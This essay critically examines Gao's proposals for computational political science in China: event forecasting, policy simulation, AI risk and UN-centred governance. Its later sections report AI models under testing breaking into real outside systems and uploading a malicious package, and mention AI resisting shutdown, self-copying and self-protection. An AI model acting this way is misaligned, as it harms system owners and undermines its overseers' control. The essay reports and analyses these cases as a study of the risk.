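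### AI in Chinese offices since 2025

There is recent evidence that officials are adopting AI, but little evidence about the results. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI digital employees" built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their tasks included checking documents and directing residents' requests to the right office, and the district gave each a human "guardian". This arrangement resembles Meng and Wu's description of officials who move from doing the work to supervising the system. The announcement was also publicity for the district, so it is weak evidence of how well the tools performed.

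The case complicates Gao's view of dependence. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a district can run one on its own computers without sending the company its files. The district still relies on DeepSeek or a competitor for the next version, and it still needs staff who can notice when the model is wrong.

Other recent work suggests that the state and companies continue to cooperate. Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, introduces research by Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, who describe Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state and reject the idea of simple top-down control. This supports Gao's decision not to class China as a case of strong state control, at least in its relations with companies.

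The evidence on citizens is less reassuring. Luo Biliang (2025) writes that the organisers of the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou combined the health codes, spending and movements of 3 million spectators into digital profiles. They could then warn of dangerous crowding and use coupons to draw people elsewhere. The mention of health codes is slightly odd, since most places had stopped requiring them by early 2023. If the rest is right, the system probably made the crowds safer, but spectators who accepted a coupon may not have known why they received it.

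## Forecasting, simulation and the risks of advanced AI

The Hangzhou organisers predicted where crowds would form and then tried to change the outcome. Gao wants political scientists to build systems with similar aims and describes several in his January 2026 article on computational political science. His formula for the new branch is to "use computing to empower politics" (用计算赋能政治) and "use politics to guide computing" (用政治引领计算).

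Researchers can borrow methods from computer science to study old subjects such as states, parties and social movements, which is how computing empowers politics. They can also apply what they know about power to the digital revolution itself, so that politics guides computing. Most of Gao's concrete proposals concern methods. His treatment of guidance is mainly a list of questions under nine headings, from digital sovereignty to global digital governance.

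If a city ordered a system to predict which neighbourhoods will protest, accurate predictions would satisfy the first half of Gao's formula. To satisfy the second half, someone would have to ask whether the city should have such a list and what officials may do with it. Gao's formula allows for these questions, but he does not say who could refuse to build the system.

### Forecasting events from the news

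Gao contrasts the "small computation" of ordinary statistics, which uses samples, with a "big computation" (大计算) that uses all the data. He says political scientists rarely made predictions in the past because they had too little data. His main example of a remedy is GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from several decades of news reports. He calls it Google's, but the researcher Kalev Leetaru created it, and Google supports and hosts it.

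The software turns a news report into a row that records who did what to whom, where and when. A report that farmers blocked a road in Peru becomes an actor, a code for protest, a place and a date, with a score for how hostile the action was. A researcher can then count the hostile events between two countries each week and train a model to predict the next count:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ)

Here xₜ is the count in week t, and training adjusts f until its errors on past weeks are small. Gao suggests three designs for f. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. A transformer, the design behind large language models, compares all the earlier steps with one another. Informer is a version of the transformer for long series.

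GDELT contains only what the media reported, so it is not "all the data". A protest in a capital may produce fifty articles, while one in a village produces none. If a government closes a newspaper, the region it covered will seem to become calmer. The software also misclassifies stories. In *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events*, Wang, Kennedy, Lazer and colleagues (2016) checked GDELT and similar databases by hand and found that many of GDELT's supposed protests were not protests.

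Forecasts of rare events can also produce mostly false alarms, even when the model is fairly accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 counties will have serious unrest next month, and that a model identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the quiet ones. It will flag 9 counties correctly and about 50 wrongly. An official who sent police to every flagged county would be sending them to a quiet one more than four times out of five.

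Recent results for machine forecasting are nevertheless fairly encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which language models and people estimate the probability of future events. In October 2025 the best model had an error score of 0.101, against 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may have closed. These results support Gao's general hope more than his particular method, because the questions include prices and temperatures as well as politics, and a language model that reads the news works differently from a network trained on GDELT counts.

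Gao distinguishes science, which looks for causes, from engineering, which builds systems that solve practical problems, and he wants the branch to move towards "predictive science". But prediction alone is often not enough for an official to decide what to do. She may know that a county is likely to have unrest without knowing whether higher pensions would prevent it.

### A live dashboard

Gao next proposes a system that senses and analyses events in real time. It would merge data from different sources and run forecasting models on them. It would add explanations and charts, and users could ask questions in ordinary language through an interactive dashboard. Federated learning and homomorphic encryption would protect the data. He does not specify which data the system would hold or who could use it.

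The explanations would need careful reading. The dashboard might show that complaints about unpaid wages had raised a district's risk score. This would explain how the model calculated the score, but wages might still have little to do with any protest that followed.

Acting on a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was correct. If officials settle the wage dispute and nobody protests, either the forecast was wrong or the settlement prevented a protest. A model later trained on this episode may learn to associate wage complaints with calm and stop giving the warning. To check the forecasts, the city would have to record every intervention and sometimes not act on a warning, which is hard to defend if the warning concerns violence. Local officials whose careers depend on the dashboard would also have a reason to send it flattering data.

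The privacy methods address only part of what residents are likely to worry about. Even if encryption hides every person's file, the analysis can still show which neighbourhoods are most likely to complain.

Gao also wants researchers to analyse video and speech, including micro-expressions, the brief facial movements that supposedly betray hidden feelings. This is one of his weaker suggestions. Barrett, Adolphs, Marsella and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people do not always make the same facial movements when they feel a given emotion. A government that read dissatisfaction from faces would make many mistakes, and the people it misjudged could hardly contest them.

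### One policy in a simulation

The dashboard shows what is happening now. Gao proposes examining policies before they are adopted through a simulation in which software agents play different roles, respond to one another and develop new strategies. A large simulation would need many processors working together, and its operators would adjust the parameters as conditions changed.

He refers readers to a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning. In this method, each agent tries actions and gradually settles on those that raise its expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers must define a reward for every role.

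A city considering a 20-yuan charge for driving into the centre at rush hour might use phone locations and payment records to create 10,000 simulated commuters. Pensioners who pay cash on the bus and migrant workers who share phones leave few traces in these data, so the simulation would show little about how crowding on buses affects them.

The designers next set the reward, which depends on how much they assume a commuter's time is worth. Driving saves one commuter 20 minutes compared with the metro. If the designers value her time at 45 yuan an hour, the saving is worth 15 yuan and she takes the metro. At 75 yuan an hour, it is worth 25 yuan and she keeps driving. This assumption alone can decide whether the policy appears to work.

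The agents' choices then affect one another. As some drivers switch to the metro, traffic eases and driving becomes faster, so a few of them go back to driving. The simulation is useful here because a simple spreadsheet might miss this effect. However, its agents can only choose among the actions the designers gave them. Real drivers may find other options, such as parking just outside the zone, covering their number plates or persuading their employers to pay.

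Designers can get round this by giving each agent a language model and a short biography, so that it can produce actions nobody listed. But the agents then take on biases from the model's training. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese security standard that counts content damaging "social stability" among the main risks of generative AI. A model trained to meet that standard may well produce residents who complain politely about the charge but never organise against it, so the city would learn little about organised opposition, the reaction it most needs to anticipate.

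If traffic falls by 5% in some simulation runs and 30% in others, a dashboard that shows only the average will make the forecast look far more certain than it is. A transport bureau that wants the charge could also adjust the value of time until the result looked good, and present the change as calibration. The best protection would be to publish the prediction, try the charge in one district for two months and compare the two. Gao recommended local pilots for digital currency in 2019, and they would suit the charge just as well.

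Tests of simulated people have had mixed results. Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. That is impressive, but answering a survey is much easier than predicting how thousands of people will react to each other under a new rule. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the wider field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many researchers judged their simulations mainly by whether the behaviour seemed believable.

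War games have given mixed results on how language models affect decisions in a conflict. Al Majalla's *Can technology save a world hurtling toward disorder?* describes an imagined conflict between the United States and China in which a team advised by GPT-4 behaved more prudently than the human team. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of rival countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. People made the final decisions in the first game and the models made them in the second, which may explain some of the difference. These results suggest that simulations are better for identifying what to look out for in a pilot project than for replacing one.

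### Risks with little past data

Forecasting models rely on past data, but Gao thinks the greatest dangers of AI have almost no precedent. He expects progress since ChatGPT to hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. This could cause unemployment, disorder and loss of control (失业、失序、失控). He argues that because much of this has not happened yet, researchers lack the facts needed for ordinary empirical work.

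Gao offers two other methods, exploratory reasoning (探索性思辨), which starts from political philosophy and works out what might follow, and imaginative narrative (想象性叙事), which tells a story about the future that stays close to realistic conditions. He distinguishes the second from science fiction. He also wants people to begin with an ideal and build towards it, which he calls the "effect future" (效果未来). He adapts the name from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's "effective history", though Gadamer was mostly concerned with how the past already shapes our understanding.

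These methods are reasonable when data are scarce, but Gao does not explain how to tell a good story from a bad one. A story about a county where AI replaces most bookkeepers could cover who loses work first, what happens to tax revenue and which early signs would show that the story was wrong. Without such details, readers may prefer the story that suits their politics. Building towards an ideal future raises a similar problem, because people disagree about what the ideal is and Gao gives no procedure for settling the disagreement.

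He was bolder about unemployment in *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From the fantasy of monopoly to global sharing"), a 2024 article for a Marxist journal. He wrote that advanced productive forces would inevitably put large numbers of people out of work and that society should respond with social security. He thought the crisis might come first in the West because the United States was closing off its technology behind a "small yard, high fence" and would lose the foreign resources that had helped it keep its own population content. But Chinese companies have much the same reasons to replace workers, and restrictions on advanced chips don't affect most trade.

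By August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This looks more like companies hiring fewer beginners than like the mass unemployment Gao predicted, although it could be an early stage of mass unemployment.

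"Disorder" is the vaguest of the risks Gao describes, and it covers several different problems. In *论通用人工智能的新突破对世界政治经济的多重影响* (2024), on how general AI affects world politics, he expects the United States to manipulate public opinion abroad and try to subvert other governments. He also thinks general models will upset an "asymmetric balance" between China and the United States. With Zhang Haomiao, he has written about technology spreading faster than societies can adapt. A researcher would have to separate these problems before looking for evidence of any of them.

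Evidence on loss of control has also begun to accumulate. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

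The models were still doing their assigned tasks, so this case is a long way from AI permanently escaping human control. But it gives investigators actual behaviour to study, which Gao thought they lacked. It also matters for his simulations, because an agent may be less careful when it takes its surroundings for a game.

Chinese officials now discuss the same danger. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called in July 2026 for better measures to "forestall loss of control". In September a national standards body covered reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and breaking containment. MIRI, an American research group, selected statements that suggest a willingness to cooperate, so its list doesn't show how China balances safety against speed. Gao's worry also had a precedent in China. Wasil and Durgin quote the computer scientist Fang Binxing, who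 warned in 2020 about AI that might harm people to protect itself.

### Can a machine be sovereign?

Gao treats loss of control as a question of political theory. He writes that ChatGPT already shows some features of consciousness and that general AI will probably develop a consciousness of its own. "Robot sovereignty" would then form part of digital sovereignty, and he asks whether it would challenge the sovereignty of states or the autonomy of human beings.

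Gao supports the claim about consciousness with a television interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which is weak evidence on a disputed question. The political problem does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission, which was a problem for the owners regardless of whether the models felt anything.

"Sovereignty" may also be the wrong word. A sovereign state claims the right to make rules for a territory, and other states usually recognise that claim. A program that copies itself across foreign servers and resists deletion would have considerable independence but no such right. It could still weaken a state, as a criminal gang can, by making its rules hard to enforce.

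A more practical version of Gao's question is who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Suppose a Chinese company runs an agent on an American model and the agent damages a hospital's network in Brazil. The company instructed the agent, the developer trained the model, and the damage falls under Brazilian law. Brazil needs cooperation from China and the United States to find out whom it can hold accountable and how to stop the agent.

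### Technological multilateralism and the United Nations

In 2023, Gao proposed a framework of "technological multilateralism" (技术多边主义) for governing GPT technology as his answer to such cross-border problems. He set it out in the 《当代世界》 article that he later cited for the three risks. His work since then gives a good idea of the politics behind the phrase.

In the 2024 Marxist article, he describes history as a movement from tribes to states and on towards larger communities. He calls the authority of the United Nations relatively weak, and expects a global government to be built gradually, with reform centred on the UN. He sees China's role as reaching the frontier of AI and sharing the results. One obstacle he identifies is that China often picks a leading company in each field and supports it, which he fears makes the company less sensitive to the market and discourages original ideas.

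Ye Wenjie and Gao developed the theme of sharing in *GPT 的霸权秩序与 DeepSeek 的全球协商化构建* (2025), which contrasts the "hegemonic order" of GPT with the negotiated order they associate with DeepSeek. They borrow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between a "system" that runs on money and power and a "lifeworld" in which people reach agreement by talking. They treat OpenAI's closed models as the system and place DeepSeek's open models in the lifeworld, because developers anywhere can adapt them, and a permissive licence even allows closed commercial versions.

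This view has some merit, since a university in Kenya can adapt DeepSeek to local languages without asking anyone. But the university, like the Futian district government, has no say in the next version, and DeepSeek has not published its training data. Sharing a product gives people more freedom to use it, but they would need shared governance to have a say in what the developer does. The low training cost that Ye and Gao cite, about 5.5 million dollars, also excludes the company's earlier research and experiments.

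Openness also makes control harder. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, no government can recall it. Gao and Zhang had recognised this in *技术扩散基础上的整体性对齐* (2024), where they proposed keeping some models closed to slow the spread of the technology. They also wanted alignment (making models follow human rules) to cover the whole process of producing a model. Ye and Gao warn briefly that democratised technology could bring disorder, but their enthusiasm for DeepSeek overshadows this concern. Gao has not explained which models should stay closed or who would decide.

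In 2026 Gao wrote that if unrest over AI spread further, a global mechanism would have to start at the UN level. His example of such unrest was the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which writers and actors demanded limits on AI. The UN had already set up an advisory body in October 2023, which published its final report in September 2024, and by July 2026 an independent scientific panel was reporting to governments. Gao's proposal closely matches official policy, since China's Foreign Ministry had supported a UN-based institution for AI in October 2023.

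Other researchers doubt that one body will ever govern AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a collection of overlapping institutions. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, reports that participants at meetings in Geneva that July repeatedly described governance as increasingly fragmented.

Inspection would be the hardest part. To prevent loss of control, a UN body would need to know what the most capable models can do before companies release them, and perhaps be able to order a halt. It would therefore need access to laboratories that governments regard as strategic assets. Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, providers of AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. This protects a country that buys AI, but it does not oblige a country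 that develops AI to admit foreign inspectors. Gao wants a stronger global authority and also defends digital sovereignty, but he has not yet said which should take priority if inspectors ask to examine a Chinese model.
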